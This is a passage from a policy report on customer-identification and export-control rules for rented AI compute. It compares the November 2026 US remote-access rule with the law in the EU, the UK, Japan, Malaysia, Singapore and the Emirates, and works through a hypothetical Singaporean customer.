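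United States export rules cover many foreign products made with American technology. The United States therefore claims authority over a Norwegian company's chips, even though a Taiwanese factory probably made them. BIS kept the worldwide scope of these rules for advanced chips when it repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. It also ruled out the usual allowance for foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, so the chips remain covered when they are built into a Japanese server.

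But a chip that stays in the United States is neither exported nor transferred abroad, so a Chinese company can still rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia without anyone needing a licence under this rule. The rule therefore doesn't cover about 13% of the compute China accesses remotely, by the Center for Technology and Statecraft's estimate.

BIS will review licence applications case by case, so the requirement is not a ban. In January 2026 it kept a presumption of denial for chip exports to Chinese-owned companies outside China. Under the written policy, a Chinese company in Singapore therefore has a better chance of getting chips by renting them than by buying them. The biggest uncertainty in the rule is probably how BIS will use this discretion. If it approves most applications, the rule's main effect will be to give BIS information about who rents which chips.

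### Which rentals count towards the limit

The limit of 12 million TPP applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster explain that data centres are linked if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If each data centre were counted separately, a provider could serve one customer from ten buildings with 500 chips in each and never reach the limit.

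All of a data centre's Chinese customers probably count together towards the limit. Morrison Foerster refer to compute for "companies", in the plural, and advise operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves these customers from the rest. BIS's background text refers to "an entity", which might support a separate limit for each customer, but a cautious provider would add their compute together.

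Adding up Chinese customers' chips makes a big difference for a large cloud provider. A hundred Chinese customers with one eight-chip server each would together use 800 H100s, which is over the limit. If the provider's data centres are linked, it needs to identify even quite small customers to know its total. A smaller provider with one Chinese customer using 100 chips is much less likely to exceed the limit.

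A customer can avoid the limit more easily than a provider can. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected providers that have no other Chinese customers. The rented chips in each data centre would total about 11 million TPP, which is below the limit, but the customer would have 2,100 chips in all. The three clusters would not have fast links between them, which matters for a single large training run but much less for running finished models.

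A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, Spring, would therefore count. The rule also covers indirect access, so the same test would apply to a reseller's end customer.

The headquarters test does not depend on the size of a shareholding, unlike the suspended rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies. A Singaporean company with a 20% Chinese shareholder would presumably pass. A start-up that moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore and left no parent company behind might pass too. Providers can apply the test fairly easily once they know the ownership chain, but the test gives customers an incentive to move their headquarters on paper.

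### Knowledge and due diligence

The US export regulations define "knowledge" more broadly than everyday usage does. A company has knowledge if it is aware of a high probability that something is true. Officials can infer that awareness if the company consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided learning more. A provider that rented 5,000 chips to a new Singaporean company with two employees, and received the payments from Beijing, could not safely rely on the defence that it never asked about a parent company.

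Under BIS's long-standing general guidance, exporters must look out for "red flags", such as odd payment arrangements, and resolve them before going ahead. Without a red flag, they can normally rely on what the customer tells them.

BIS goes further in the November rule. It says data centres and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, as must foreign chip factories under a separate part of the rule. This includes checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in China or the other listed countries. A provider therefore has to look into minority shareholders, even though the licence requirement depends on where a company is headquartered.

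This comes close to a customer identification rule, but failing to check a customer may not itself be a violation. If a US provider never checked a large customer that turned out to be an entirely Belgian company, it would have broken the law under the 2024 proposal. Under the November rule, nobody would have needed a licence, and it is doubtful whether BIS could or would penalise the provider. BIS does say companies are "required" to do due diligence, but as part of complying with the licence requirement. Its summary of the rule also does not mention a standing register of customers that the government could consult.

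The table compares the two approaches for some typical customers. It assumes that the 2024 proposal had become law in its original form.

| Customer and rental | 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian individual, one ordinary server from a US provider | Provider verifies identity | Does not apply |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, 1,000 H100s in Virginia from a US provider | Provider verifies identity and beneficial owners | Does not apply, as the chips stay in the US |
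| Same subsidiary, 1,000 H100s in Norway from a British provider using its own chips | Does not apply | Licence needed |
| Same subsidiary, 1,000 H100s in Malaysia from a US provider's foreign subsidiary | Does not apply | Licence needed |
| German company, 50,000 H100s in Germany from a US provider | Provider verifies identity and may have to report the training run | No licence, once due diligence rules out a Chinese parent |

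The two approaches overlap little. The November rule does almost nothing to help a government trace hackers or see who trains large models, and the proposal would have done nothing to keep Chinese companies away from advanced chips in Norway or Malaysia.

### The exemption for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

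This exemption is large in practice, since ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all run enormous recommender systems. It is also difficult to check, because customers can use the same H100s to recommend videos one week and train a language model the next. The rest of the rule depends on who the customer is, which a provider can establish from documents before it signs the contract. To apply the exemption, the provider has to know what the chips are doing for as long as the contract lasts.

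A provider could ask the customer for a written assurance, which would at least make the customer liable for breaking it. Technical monitoring would be more convincing, but it would be much more intrusive for an ally's cloud industry than checking a company register. I think other countries that copy the November rule should be wary of copying this exemption without a way to verify it.

### Existing rentals

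Data centres that were already renting significant compute to Chinese companies when BIS published the rule have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Counted from 19 November, that period ends on 17 February 2027, about four weeks after comments close, so they will have to apply before they know whether BIS intends to change the rule.

Many of the deals described earlier, including ByteDance's with Oracle in Malaysia and Tencent's with Datasection in Japan, probably come under this provision unless the recommender exemption covers them. Deals that had not started need a licence from the start. ByteDance's plan for 36,000 B200s with Aolani Cloud may be one of these.

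A data centre that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for a provider that needs new chips every year or two, but rather weak for one that already has all the chips it wants.

Applying for a licence also carries a risk, because the provider has to tell BIS about a rental that BIS may think was unlawful from the start. Morrison Foerster warns that BIS makes "significant but contestable" assertions in the rule about the legal status of earlier deployments that Chinese companies used remotely. Most large providers will presumably apply anyway, because the contracts are public knowledge.

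### Licences for five countries

Separately, companies now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customers are. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. The requirement is aimed more at smuggling than at rental, because BIS is concerned here with diversion.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly. Oracle can therefore bring chips into Malaysia without the country licence, while a Japanese or British neocloud building there needs one. Oracle still needs a licence under the remote-access part of the rule to rent those chips to ByteDance, but for any other customer it has an advantage over competitors from allied countries.

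This makes a common standard harder to negotiate. A British provider could follow identification rules identical to Oracle's and still face a licence requirement that Oracle does not. The United States could offer to extend the exemption to providers from countries that adopt the common standard. This would build on the existing rule, which exempts companies based on where they are headquartered in exchange for reports.

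BIS also warns in the rule that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. It could also put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List. BIS's summary does not explain how much a government would have to do to avoid being seen as tolerating evasion, but a country that does not require providers to ask who owns their customers would struggle to argue that it had done enough.

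### Customer checks as a condition of selling chips to China

The most detailed customer checks in current US rules apply to compute providers inside China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, allows case-by-case review of exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse these exports. To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter has to meet a long list of conditions, several of which concern the people who will use the chips remotely.

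The exporter must obtain a description of the buyer's know-your-customer procedures and give it to BIS. The procedures must keep out military and military-intelligence users, companies on the Entity List and certain others. The exporter must also list the intended remote users that are in China, Russia, Iran or five other named places, or that have their headquarters or ultimate parent there. For a Chinese cloud company, that list could include most of its customers.

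If the buyer rents out the chips, the buyer and its customers may not pass on the weights of a model trained on them (the numbers that make up the finished model) to any user that the exporter did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. They also may not give a barred party remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips. These conditions still apply to a customer's model after the customer loses access to the chips.

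The duties fall on the exporter, which must get the information and assurances from its buyer. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications, but it would probably need the Chinese government's help to inspect the customer records of a cloud company in Shanghai. Conditions like these would work much better in an allied country, where the regulator could inspect the records itself and a provider would have more to lose by lying.

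Attaching customer checks to chip licences could also spread quickly, because a government may be able to do it even without the power to regulate compute providers directly. But the checks would cover only the licensed chips, so a provider might have to treat customers differently depending on which chips they used.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would provide a firmer legal basis by letting BIS regulate remote access by foreign persons. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS most of its powers, already lets it regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the House passed its version of the bill by 369 votes to 22. The Senate has its own version, and both chambers would have to pass the same text before the president could sign it. The bill does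 not appear to have become law.

The House bill would give BIS a power but would not itself require any provider to identify or refuse a customer. BIS would still have to write rules, choose a threshold and decide which customers to cover.

The November rule has made the bill less urgent but not redundant. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access itself, including a Chinese company's rental of chips in Virginia, which export controls cannot reach. BIS would also no longer have to treat a new customer as a "transfer" of chips that have not moved, an interpretation that a provider might challenge in court. A statute would also be more likely to survive a change of policy than a rule, which the next administration can withdraw.

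If the United States regulates rentals abroad but not at home, it is asking allies such as Norway and Japan to accept restrictions on their data centres that do not apply to those in Virginia. A customer turned away in Norway could then lawfully rent from an American competitor.

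## What allied and partner countries require

The European Union has no law that requires compute providers in general to identify their customers. It does ban European companies from supplying high-performance computing to the Russian government and organisations in Russia, which is the clearest rule outside the United States on who may rent AI chips. Malaysia has had a permit rule for advanced AI chips since July 2025, but it applies when chips leave the country.

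The table compares eight governments on the same four questions. It includes Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, which are not on Heim and Egan's list of allies, because both host too much AI compute to leave out of a common standard. All eight governments apply United Nations sanctions, so the table omits customers on UN sanctions lists.

| | Must compute providers identify customers? | Above what amount? | Who may not rent? | Who enforces the nearest rules? |
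|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | No general duty | No stated minimum for the Russia ban | Russian government and organisations established in Russia | Member states' authorities |
| United Kingdom | None known | None known | No group known beyond sanctions lists | Department for Business and Trade, Treasury |
| Japan | None known | None known | No group known beyond sanctions lists | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry |
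| South Korea | None known | None known | No group known beyond sanctions lists | Trade ministry |
| Australia | None known | None known | No group known beyond sanctions lists | Departments of Defence and of Foreign Affairs and Trade |
| Singapore | None known | None known | No group known beyond sanctions lists | Singapore Customs |
| Malaysia | Not under the 2025 chip rule | Not applicable | Nobody under the chip rule, which covers shipments | Strategic Trade Secretariat |
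| United Arab Emirates | None known | None known | No group known beyond sanctions lists | Executive Office for Control and Non-Proliferation |

The entries for the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are "none known" rather than "no". They are provisional because a regulator can put customer checks into licence conditions or unpublished guidance, where they are hard to find. A government negotiating a common standard should ask each partner for written answers to the same questions.

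Four differences between countries' rules matter most for a common standard: whether renting a chip counts as exporting it, what links a customer to a barred country, which customers existing identity checks cover, and whether a provider may follow another country's rules.

### Whether renting counts as exporting

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation controls goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), which updated the list of controlled items, restates that these items need authorisation when they leave the EU, pass through it, or reach another country with the help of a European broker. A chip in Frankfurt meets none of these conditions when a company in Singapore uses it over the internet.

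Adding more chips to the export control list would not restrict remote access to them. Baker McKenzie (2025) reports that the update covers advanced computing chips, for example field-programmable devices, whose circuits the user can reconfigure. A company may need permission to ship a listed chip to Singapore, but not to let a Singaporean customer use the same chip remotely in Frankfurt. American law had the same gap until November 2026.

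The regulation is unclear about software and technology, because sending these abroad electronically can also be an export. AmCham EU, which represents American companies in Europe, warned in *Enhancing clarity on export controls in cloud computing* (2025) that member states could interpret the rules for cloud services differently. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's European trade association, asked the EU in *Proposed guidelines on export controls for intangible technology transfers* (2025) to say that access to a hosted service is not an export as long as the user neither downloads the software nor sees its underlying code.

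That would settle the matter for software as a service, but it applies less clearly to infrastructure as a service. A customer who rents whole servers usually has administrator access and can copy whatever the provider installed on them, such as drivers and programming tools. This matters only if some of that software is controlled, which will be rare. Most of the valuable software on a rented cluster belongs to the customer.

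DIGITALEUROPE also proposes that a customer who uses a cloud service to send controlled technology abroad should count as the exporter. It argues that providers generally don't know what their users send or to whom. If the EU accepted this proposal, compute providers would have even less reason under export law to ask who their customers are. European law would become clearer but move further from the American position.

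The industry group DIGITALEUROPE (2021) argued that the EU should follow the United States and the United Kingdom, neither of which treated software-as-a-service as an export. That argument is somewhat weaker now that the United States controls the chips used in many compute rentals.

European authorities have some power over unlisted items and services. The Dual-Use Regulation lets them require a licence for an unlisted item that may help make weapons of mass destruction, or that has a military use in a country under an arms embargo. It has similar provisions on "technical assistance", a term broad enough that a regulator might apply it to a rented cluster on which somebody was designing missiles. It would be much harder to apply the term to a cluster rented by a Chinese robotics company with no known military work.

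EU member states can also add their own export controls to the EU's. The Official Journal of the European Union (2026) publishes these extra controls on unlisted items, which can apply, for example, where an exporter merely suspects a weapons use. Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list* names the Netherlands, France, Spain and Italy, along with the United Kingdom, among the countries with national controls, and warns of a patchwork of rules within the single market. A common standard that relied on European export law could therefore need agreement from several national licensing authorities as well as from the EU.

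### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia's rule is a directive its trade ministry issued on 14 July 2025 under the Strategic Trade Act. The Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners explains the procedure in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025). Anyone intending to export advanced AI chips, or to move them through Malaysia, must notify the Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days ahead if they know or believe that the chips may be used for weapons of mass destruction. The Secretariat then decides whether to approve the shipment, which cannot go ahead without a permit.

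A company that deliberately breaks the rule faces a fine of up to 20 million ringgit (roughly $5 million), and an individual faces up to ten years in prison. Even an unintentional breach can cost a company 10 million ringgit.

The ministry's public description of the rule differed from the directive. Its statement said that all exports, transhipment and transit of high-performance American AI chips would need a permit, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025). The directive is narrower because it depends on a suspected weapons use, but broader because it covers chips from any country. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* also describes a control that depends on knowledge or reasonable belief about weapons. Rahmat Lim & Partners say it is not yet clear whether the ministry will demand notice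 in every case.

A cautious exporter will probably notify the Secretariat anyway. But negotiators need to know which version of the Malaysian rule officials apply before counting it as part of a common standard. If officials apply the directive as written, an exporter needs no permit under it to send H100s to a Chinese online retailer when nothing suggests a link to a weapons programme.

On either reading, the rule does not cover rental. ByteDance uses Oracle's chips in Johor without taking them out of Malaysia, so neither company has an export to notify. The rule could help against smuggling, which was the ministry's aim. The Sun's *Malaysia requires permits for US-origin AI chip exports to tighten regulations* reports that the ministry was also considering whether to add these chips to its Strategic Items List. Exporters of listed items normally need a permit whether or not they suspect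 anything, so listing would bring the law closer to the public statement, but it would still control only shipments.

### What ties a customer to a barred country

The EU avoided the question of exports when it restricted computing for Russia. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2032* (2025), adopted that October, restricts certain AI, high-performance computing and quantum computing services on the ground that they improve Russia's technological capabilities. According to Crowell & Moring's *EU Adopts 19th Sanctions Package Against Russia* (2025), the restricted services include access to AI models, to platforms for training or running them, and to computing on graphics processors such as the H100.

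The EU restriction is broader than the November 2026 US rule in two ways. The Council mentions no minimum amount, so a European provider should assume it is barred from renting even one H100 to a company in Moscow. The restriction also covers finished AI services, whereas the US rule concerns access to the chips.

The EU wording defines the customer more narrowly than the US rule. The Council refers to the Russian government and to organisations "established in Russia". The US rule also takes into account where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. It would therefore cover a Dubai subsidiary of a Russian bank, but the EU wording does not obviously do so because the subsidiary is established in Dubai. EU sanctions law does forbid companies from knowingly taking part in schemes to evade a ban, and a subsidiary passing the compute on to Moscow would be a clear example. It is less clear whether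 the law would apply if the subsidiary used the chips for its own business in Dubai.

Private individuals also seem to fall outside the computing restriction. In the same decision, the Council restricted cryptocurrency services for Russian nationals and residents as well as organisations, but for computing it mentioned only the government and organisations. A programmer in Moscow renting a few chips in her own name would be a minor gap, but the EU could easily have covered her with the wording it used for cryptocurrency.

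The ban in effect requires limited customer identification, because a provider has to know where its customer is established. A company-register extract normally shows this. EU sanctions law protects a company that did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaking a ban. This resembles the American "knowledge" standard, but the European provider has less to find out, because it does not have to trace the chain of ownership to the top to decide whether a customer is "established in Russia".

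The decision also treats renting chips differently from buying them, a difference the United States has just tried to remove. The Council added 45 organisations, some outside Russia, to a list of companies that support Russia's military industry. European exporters face tighter restrictions on selling dual-use goods to anyone on that list. But on the Council's wording, the computing restriction does not cover listed companies established in third countries, so such a company could be unable to buy a chip from a European company but still able to rent one.

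The ban's legal form may be its most useful feature for a common standard. The EU restricted remote computing directly as a service, so it did not have to argue that a chip had moved. It could in principle restrict Chinese customers in the same way. The obstacle is political, because sanctions need the agreement of all twenty-seven member states, which agree about Russia's war but not necessarily about Chinese technology companies.

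### Identity checks written for other businesses

Two EU laws contain identity checks that look like a starting point for compute, but neither covers the people who rent it.

The Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces to identify traders that sell to consumers. A trader must supply its name, contact details, proof of identity, payment account and any trade-register number before it can use the marketplace. The marketplace must make its best efforts to check that this information is reliable, and suspend a trader that does not correct false information. A compute provider that sells its own capacity is not such a marketplace. Even on a website where many small owners offered their chips to consumers, the Act would require checks on the owners, who are the sellers, whereas governments want to identify the buyers for every purpose discussed so far.

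The NIS2 directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, imposes a similar duty for internet domain names. Registries and the companies that register names must keep accurate records of who holds each one, verify them, and give them to people with a legitimate reason to ask. This helps investigators find the owner of a fraudulent website. Cloud and data-centre companies come under other parts of NIS2, which require them to manage security risks, report serious incidents and register with the authorities, but not to tell the authorities who their customers are.

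Requirements also vary somewhat under national law. France, for example, has long required hosting companies to keep data that can identify people who publish content through them. This duty to keep records is weaker than a duty to verify them, and it concerns publishing content, which a company does not do when it trains a model.

The EU relies on developers to report who is training the largest models. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission when a general-purpose model reaches the threshold for "systemic risk", which the law presumes at 10^25 training operations. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also puts its safety duties for very large models on the developer. These laws work well for a company that wants to sell its model in Europe or Korea and has a reputation to protect. They are much less effective for a developer that trains a model in Frankfurt,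 keeps it private and tells nobody. A report from the compute provider would be a useful check on such developers, and the EU and South Korea already have thresholds that could trigger one.

### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

In June 2026, the European Commission proposed a law specifically about cloud computing, the *Cloud and AI Development Act*. It aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and to reduce dependence on foreign providers, three of which control over 70% of the European cloud market. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal before it can become law.

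The proposal would add little or nothing to customer identification. The Commission's list of the information that companies and governments would exchange covers matters such as audits, national strategies and applications for official recognition, but not the identity of a provider's customers. The Commission would also monitor the availability of compute in the EU and demand for it, which would show the size of the market but not who was renting compute.

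The proposed EU Cloud and AI Development Act could make it harder for European providers to follow American rules. It would create four "assurance levels" for cloud services sold to public bodies. According to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), an analysis by Covington lawyers, nearly every provider selling to the public sector would have to meet level 1, and more sensitive uses could require a higher level. At level 2, a provider under foreign control would have to take measures to avoid exposure to other countries' sanctions and trade controls.

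Suppose an American provider refuses to serve a company with a Chinese parent from its Frankfurt data centre because US trade controls require a licence that the provider does not have. If the provider also wants to host a German hospital's records at level 2, it will have to show that US trade controls cannot affect that service. It might do this by separating the two businesses, but the American rule would then put it at a commercial disadvantage.

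Level 3 normally requires a provider to be European. The Commission could exempt providers from an approved third country, but only if that country does not oblige them to enforce sanctions, embargoes or similar measures. Measures that are legitimate under EU or member state law are excluded from this condition. If the EU adopted its own version of a customer rule, a provider that applied it would be following both European and American law, and the conflict with the condition would largely disappear. The proposal therefore gives American providers a commercial reason to want a common standard.

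Approval also depends on whether the Commission has decided that the country protects personal data adequately. The United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea have these adequacy decisions, but Australia and Singapore do not. The United States has one that covers companies that join a data-protection scheme. An EU standard tied to this approval process would therefore start with a different group of allies from the one Heim and Egan proposed.

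These rules concern cloud services for public bodies, so they would not apply directly to a contract between a neocloud and a Chinese technology company. Providers seeking levels 2 to 4 would need an independent audit, with a yearly review, and each member state would name an authority to enforce the system. If the EU later required customer checks, the same auditors and authorities could inspect them.

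### The United Kingdom, the Asia-Pacific partners and the Emirates

Much of the United Kingdom's export law comes from the EU's, and the two remain close. It also allows the government to require a licence for items with a military use in an embargoed country, and for this purpose it treats China as embargoed. That could matter if a British company exported chips to a data centre abroad that served the Chinese military. But it gives a provider in London little reason to investigate an ordinary company with Chinese owners.

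Japan and Australia have both extended identification duties from banks to other businesses. Japan's anti-money-laundering law requires companies that rent out postal addresses or answer telephones for clients to check who those clients are, because criminals use these services to seem legitimate. Australia extended its law to lawyers, accountants and estate agents in July 2026. Either country could probably add compute providers to its existing system of forms, inspectors and penalties, though money-laundering officials may know little about AI chips.

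Australia also collects ownership information about certain data centres under its critical-infrastructure law. Such information would help in a case like Megaspeed, where the ownership of the provider itself is in doubt.

Singapore controls exports, transhipment and the electronic transfer of sensitive technology under its Strategic Goods (Control) Act. Its ministers said in 2025 that the country had no legal duty to enforce other governments' unilateral export controls, but would act against companies that used deception to evade them. The authorities may therefore have a case against a customer that lies about its owners when renting compute from a Singaporean provider, but they may have none against a customer that tells the truth and is restricted only by American law. Singapore would need its own rule before it could enforce a common ban.

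The United Arab Emirates controls sensitive goods through its Executive Office for Control and Non-Proliferation, which also handles UN sanctions. The strictest checks on people who rent AI chips there probably come from promises that Emirati companies and officials made to the US government to obtain the chips. These promises are not general Emirati law, so a local provider that never made them may not have to follow them.

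### Common ground on abusive hosting companies

Several allies have already agreed on what a basic customer check should contain. On 19 November 2025, nine agencies from six countries published *Bulletproof Defense* (CISA, 2025), a guide to "bulletproof" hosting companies, which knowingly rent servers to cyber criminals and ignore complaints and court orders. The agencies are the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), National Security Agency, FBI and Defense Department Cyber Crime Center, and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

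Bulletproof hosts increasingly resell servers that they have leased from legitimate companies, which may not know what is going on. The agencies therefore recommend that internet service providers establish "know your customer" capabilities and vet prospective customers before leasing anything to them. They suggest collecting:

- personal data and authenticated proof of identity
- bank details, which the customer can confirm with a payment of one cent
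- company details, including a Legal Entity Identifier, a code that identifies a company in an international register

The one-cent payment shows that the customer controls a bank account, so the provider can benefit from the identity check that the bank should have done when the account was opened. The agencies also recommend that the customer send a verification code to the provider, instead of the provider sending one to the customer as usual. Bulletproof hosts often use email addresses and telephone numbers that can receive messages but cannot send them, so the usual procedure would not expose these hosts.

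The guide is voluntary and recommends that providers follow privacy law when they collect this information. It sets no minimum contract size, names no nationality to refuse, and does not call for providers to trace beneficial owners. It therefore helps to trace criminals but does little for export control or for identifying who trains the largest models. ByteDance's subsidiary Spring could presumably have supplied every item on the list without mentioning ByteDance.

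The agencies also hope that pressure on bulletproof hosts will force criminals to use legitimate providers, which respond to complaints and to the police. That would make attackers easier to trace, but it would work against export controls, because a restricted customer that moves to a reputable provider still gets access to the chips.

Even so, the document is a useful starting point for negotiations. Officials from six countries have signed the same list of checks, so they would not need to first settle whether a provider may ask for proof of identity. Japan, South Korea and Singapore did not sign it, and the Netherlands is the only EU member that did.

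The guide also suggests that internet service providers could enforce checks without legislation by agreeing a code of conduct and making it binding in the contracts under which they exchange traffic. They could block a network's malicious addresses for a set period, such as 90 days, and repeat the block if the network had not removed the abusive customers. Compute providers do not depend on one another in quite the same way, although a hyperscaler that leases chips from a neocloud could put similar conditions in the lease.

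### One customer in eight places

Larkfield Robotics is a hypothetical company with its headquarters in Singapore. Its Singaporean founders own 60% and control it, and a technology company in Beijing owns the other 40%. Neither Larkfield nor its shareholders are on a sanctions list. Larkfield wants to rent 500 H100s for a year to train warehouse robots, which would cost about $11 million at $2.50 per chip-hour.

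In the EU, a provider in Frankfurt must make sure that Larkfield is not established in Russia and that the contract would not benefit anyone under EU sanctions. A company-register extract and a search of the sanctions lists for Larkfield and whoever controls it should be enough. EU law allows the provider to serve Larkfield without asking what the Beijing shareholder does or what Larkfield will compute.

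A British provider should likewise search the UK sanctions lists, and it can probably serve Larkfield. The provider would have more to consider if Larkfield said its robots were for the Chinese army. Providers in Japan, South Korea and Australia appear to be in a similar position. They should screen Larkfield against their own countries' lists, but no known rule in any of the three requires them to refuse a customer because a Chinese company owns 40% of it.

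For a provider in Singapore, Larkfield is a local company with a local registration number. The provider should check the sanctions lists and can probably then sign the contract. In Malaysia, the chip directive requires no notice because the chips will stay in the data centre. If Larkfield later wanted the provider to ship the chips to Singapore, the provider would have to consider whether they might be used for weapons of mass destruction. A provider in the Emirates should check the UN and local lists, and then read the conditions under which it obtained its chips, since these may require it to ask more questions than Emirati law does.

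In all eight places, the duty to investigate the Beijing shareholder comes mainly from the November 2026 US rule. After investigating the stake, the provider should find that it needs no licence to serve Larkfield, which is headquartered in Singapore and has no Chinese parent.

If the Beijing company raises its stake to 80%, it takes control and becomes Larkfield's ultimate parent. No known local rule in the eight places would treat Larkfield differently as a result. Under the US rule, Larkfield would now count as Chinese, but its 500 chips amount to only 7.9 million TPP, below the limit of 12 million. Whether the provider needs a licence therefore depends on who else uses the data centre. If a provider in Osaka already rents 300 H100s to other Chinese companies, Larkfield would bring the total to 800, or about 12.6 million TPP, and the provider would probably need a licence. A competitor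 with no Chinese customers could sign the same contract without waiting for one.

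## Deciding which services, customers and amounts of compute to cover

Larkfield's contract in Osaka depended on a limit of 12 million TPP, which the US government set on its own. Countries that want a common standard have to agree first on which services and customers it covers, and then on a limit like this one.

### Platforms as well as infrastructure

The narrowest option is to cover only infrastructure as a service. The Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act does this, using a definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under that definition, an infrastructure customer can choose its own software, including the operating system, while a platform customer supplies only its code and data.

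IAPS argues that the Senate definition is too narrow, because a company can train the same model on a managed platform. For example, a customer could upload its training code and data to a platform, which would run the job on 1,000 H100s and return the finished model. An infrastructure-only rule would not require the provider to identify this customer, even though it used the same chips for the same purpose as an infrastructure customer. Providers could also remove existing customers from the rule's scope by adding a management layer and calling the service a platform.

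IAPS wants the bill to add platform services, and to mention managed services on which a customer can develop, train, fine-tune or operate an AI model. Platform services are a very broad category, and their customers include shops that host their websites on a managed service. This breadth matters less in the bill, which covers only access to items on the US export control list, such as advanced chips. Allies that copied the service definition without limiting it to listed chips would have to identify the owners of a great many websites.

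The 2024 US proposal instead covered services that let customers run software of their choosing, and Morrison Foerster note that these included managed services. A test like this is better than the NIST labels because it depends on what the customer can do, so a provider cannot avoid it by renaming a product.

The fine-tuning services that some AI companies sell are still a difficult case. The customer supplies only data, and the company's own software adjusts the company's own model. Because the customer runs no code, the 2024 test would probably exclude these services, while the IAPS wording would include them. A sensible dividing line is whether the customer can take the finished model away, because if it cannot, the company can still cut off the customer's access.

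### Finished AI services

Adding software as a service would extend the standard beyond people who rent chips to people who use AI models. Without this, a restricted customer that cannot rent chips may still be able to use an American model over the internet. IAPS points out that the House version of the bill seems to cover such services, which would give BIS clear authority over access to American models.

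That authority is currently doubtful. The Commerce Secretary told the AI developer Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals. Anthropic shut off access to the models, but IAPS says it is unclear whether existing law covers remote use of a model whose weights stay in the United States. IAPS suggests that Congress use the bill to settle what BIS may control.

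A standard for compute does not suit finished services well, however. Thousands of users may share one server for a few seconds each, so a TPP limit cannot usefully be applied to them. In *Beyond Training*, a study of rules for running AI models, Ansari (2026) adds that providers would have to apply customer checks to huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by programs. Allies would do better to cover access to models in a separate agreement.

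### Data-centre space, resellers and in-house use

In colocation, a company owns its chips but rents space for them from a data centre operator, which also supplies power and cooling. Requiring operators to identify their tenants would help governments find large clusters they did not know about, and providers whose ownership is unclear, as Megaspeed's was.

A data centre operator that bills its tenants for electricity may not know what is in the racks. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 760 H100s need roughly one megawatt, and a megawatt of ordinary servers looks the same on the bill. A modest rule would require the operator to record who owns the equipment of any tenant that draws more than about a megawatt. The tenant would be responsible for identifying anyone who rents its chips.

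The standard also has to cover resellers, but deciding who should identify their customers is harder. If the owner of the chips, the neocloud that leases them and the reseller each had to identify the final user, that user would have to submit its documents three times. Making the company with the direct contract responsible avoids this repetition. However, only the owner may be able to notice a customer that rents 300 chips from each of three resellers of the same cluster. Resellers would need to pass an identifier for each customer up to the owner, preferably a code, because the owner is often a competitor that would want their customer list.

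Heim and colleagues would also cover companies' use of their own chips. If Alibaba, which runs its own cloud business, trained a model in one of its foreign data centres, it would have no customer to identify. Egan and Heim thought the United States would probably need new legal authority to cover in-house use.

### Foreign customers or all customers

The 2024 US proposal covered only foreign customers. This makes some sense for a country acting alone, because its police can already find domestic customers fairly easily, but much less when several countries apply the same rule to one another's customers.

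If each of the eight allies checked only foreign customers, their rules would be identical, but whether a company had to identify itself would still depend on where it rented compute. A Japanese company would have to do so in seven of the countries but not in Japan. A company that wanted to avoid the checks could rent at home or, if the rules defined "foreign" by place of registration, set up a subsidiary wherever it wanted to rent.

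The eight allies could instead define "foreign" as outside the group. A customer registered in any member country would then be exempt in all of them, so the exemption would be only as reliable as the group's least reliable company register. Larkfield, as a Singaporean company, would stay exempt even after its Beijing shareholder took control. The allies could deny the exemption to companies with owners outside the group, but providers would then have to trace every company's owners, and the exemption would save them almost no work.

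A rule that covers only foreign customers is also nearly useless for identifying who trains the most capable models, at least in the United States, where many leading developers are domestic.

Checking everyone has drawbacks. The 2021 order covers foreign customers, so the US government would need a new order or statute to cover Americans, some of whom will object to proving their identity to rent a server. The Bureau of Industry and Security reports that the companies and groups that commented on the order in 2021 generally supported verifying all prospective customers, although most worried about the expense. Setting a threshold would exempt most individuals from the more intrusive checks. Nationality would then matter only for access rules, under which a provider could still treat a Chinese company differently from a Canadian one.

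### Capacity and total operations

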